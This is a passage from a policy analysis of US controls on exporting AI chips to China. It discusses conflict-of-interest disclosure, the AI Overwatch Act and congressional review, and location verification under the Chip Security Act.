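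Reviews would require few resources once BIS had reliable supply data. The main risk of capture is in the formula, because a company that persuaded officials to use 6 billion instead of 8 billion would benefit at every later review. BIS should publish the formula before it collects the figures, so that nobody can choose the number to fit a particular product.

### Disclosure and opposing experts

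BIS could require anyone who submits a study to disclose who paid for it, who supplied the data and whether the funder could change the conclusions. Medical research gives good reason to ask. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of research on drugs and medical devices, found that company-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than others.

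Disclosing a conflict of interest may do little good by itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. BIS staff have more expertise than the volunteers, but they too might struggle to judge how far to adjust a company's figure.

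Letting a well-informed opponent examine the study is more useful. The International Trade Commission lets lawyers for opposing companies see confidential business data if they promise not to share it with their clients. BIS could give cleared engineers and economists similar access to a claimant's figures, pay them for their time and publish a version of their criticisms. A specialist who saw Nvidia's report on Huawei, for example, would probably have noticed that it seemed to count dies as chips.

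An opposing expert may also have interests, as Anthropic's engineers would if they criticized Nvidia's claims about training models on Huawei chips. BIS could choose critics from universities and government laboratories as well as rival companies, and apply the disclosure rules to all of them. It would also have to limit the number of submissions, so that the best-funded side could not win by submitting the most.

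### Congressional review and the AI Overwatch Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, 11 days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors.

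The House text of June 2026 would make several changes to sales of AI chips to China and other countries of concern:

- BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days before if it did so in the summer. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution.
- BIS would have to certify that the buyer would not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, and include the analysis behind its conclusion.
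- BIS would have to refuse licenses for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. It would also have to refuse them for many less powerful chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026.
- Existing licenses would end, and BIS could approve no new ones until 14 days after Congress received the strategy on AI.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the 30-day review copies the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That precedent suggests Congress would rarely block a license. A President can veto a joint resolution, so opponents generally need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia.

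Congress can still influence a sale by threatening a public fight, and notice would give it information much earlier. BIS had issued the H200 approvals by May 2026, but the House committee did not publish them until November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals covered 21 applications, averaging about 42,000 chips each. Congressional staff could reasonably examine that many applications, although checking a buyer's military ties would require expertise that many committees lack.

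The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, required the same notice but did not mention a joint resolution in its review procedure. Both texts required BIS to certify that a sale would not harm the American advantage in total installed processing power. This requirement is close to the test of total computing power that Part 768 lacks, but it sets no numerical threshold. Because every chip sent to China narrows the gap a little, a strict reading could rule out almost any sale, while a loose one might rule out none.

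As with the MATCH Act, putting the limits in a statute would make them harder for a President to trade away but also harder to correct. Under both the House and Senate texts of the AI Overwatch Act, BIS could not change the chip limits until two years after it delivered the strategy, and any change after that would need a majority vote of an interagency committee. If Huawei mass-produced a chip equal to the best permitted American one before then, BIS would have to ask Congress to change the limits.

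The limits also follow existing products. A TPP limit of 21,000 allows the H200 and AMD's MI325X, as the January 2026 rule does. A new chip with the H20's specifications would need a license because of its fast memory, but it would also avoid the outright ban because its TPP and performance density fall just below the bill's limits.

Banks described the bill as a way to reinforce Trump's policy. The version he secured in the Senate's annual defense bill in July would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That is more cautious than a permanent limit, because Congress would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing the ban. Faisal reports that by December the bill also addressed Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

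The administration has not welcomed further restrictions on older chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", now that the government had limited remote access. A BIS spokesperson said the department had long told Congress about its H200 licensing decisions. If so, formal notice would add little work for BIS, though the waiting period would still slow sales.

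Nvidia opposed an earlier Banks bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. With White House support, it kept that bill out of the 2025 defense package. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the new provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By the December 3 hearing, Nvidia's public position seemed to have changed. Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million fighting his legislation and now claimed to support it.

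Neither the AI Overwatch Act nor the Chip Security Act was law as of December 5. Like the MATCH Act, both were due to join the annual defense bill after Tim Scott's approval. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Congress was likely to pass all three by the end of the year. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at most a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Trump had a strong reason to sign the defense bill because it contained military funding he wanted.

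Congress is also open to capture. Companies can lobby its members over the definition of a controlled chip, and one changed number in a thousand-page defense bill may attract little attention. Members who want to look tough on China have an incentive to restrict chips even when the evidence is weak. The public can at least read a statute, whereas it could not read the White House's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia systems.

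### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A government that cannot tell where chips are may have to restrict sales to whole countries to stop a few buyers from smuggling them. With reliable location checks, it could allow more sales to Malaysia, for example, and act only against the data centers where chips went missing. The checks would also weaken the argument that chips cannot be controlled.

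The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require such checks. The version on the U.S. Congress website gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user. It would also spend a year studying further measures, such as tamper protection, and could later require them, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

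The bill would allow chips to be tracked through inspections, statements from companies about where their chips are, or signals from the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the signals as the toughest option.

A trusted server can limit where a chip could be by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply in less than 26 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong.

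A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light does in fiber, so a chip in China cannot appear to be next to the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a computer in Singapore. It also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, although a chip that stops responding would give inspectors a reason to visit.

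The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former chip designer, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters who asked for confirmation. Foster's account is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly since he supports the bill.

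Other evidence also suggests that tracking chips is feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. That requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that all tracking is infeasible. Reliably tracking millions of chips whose owners are trying to cheat is harder, and nobody has tested it at that scale.

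The trade associations want companies to show that the technology works worldwide before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that nobody can test a system on a global scale without deploying it. A staged rollout would address both points. BIS could first require the technology for new chips going to the few countries it considers high-risk, publish the failure rate, and extend the requirement if the results were good.

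Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also warned in August 2025 that building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. His warning resembles the case against key recovery in the 1990s, but it applies much less to a location check that cannot read data or turn the chip off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill bars features that would weaken cybersecurity, excludes consumer hardware and postpones more intrusive measures until after a study. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, so the White House was not opposed to the idea in principle.

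American companies could still lose sales because of tracking. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, it cited American proposals to put tracking in chips. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a Chinese chip without tracking if they could get a good enough one. For now, Huawei's limited supply makes that a small risk outside China.

The risk of capture is greatest if Nvidia designs the tracking system, runs it and reports the results to BIS. Relying on company statements would be the cheapest option to administer and the easiest to abuse. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's site visits did not settle whether anyone had diverted chips. BIS or an independent operator should hold the location records and choose which data centers to inspect.

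Better incentives for insiders to report violations would also help. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports. An employee who saw workers removing chips from servers could expose a smuggling scheme that the tracking data had missed. Rewards would also attract false reports, which BIS would need staff to sort through.

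Location checks would not show who was using a chip, so BIS would still need the remote access rule and records of data centers' customers. McGuire points out that US controls also do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies' affiliates inside the United States. One such affiliate, Aivres, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to determine how many chips went to each overseas data center, which would also give any new tracking system an accurate starting count.
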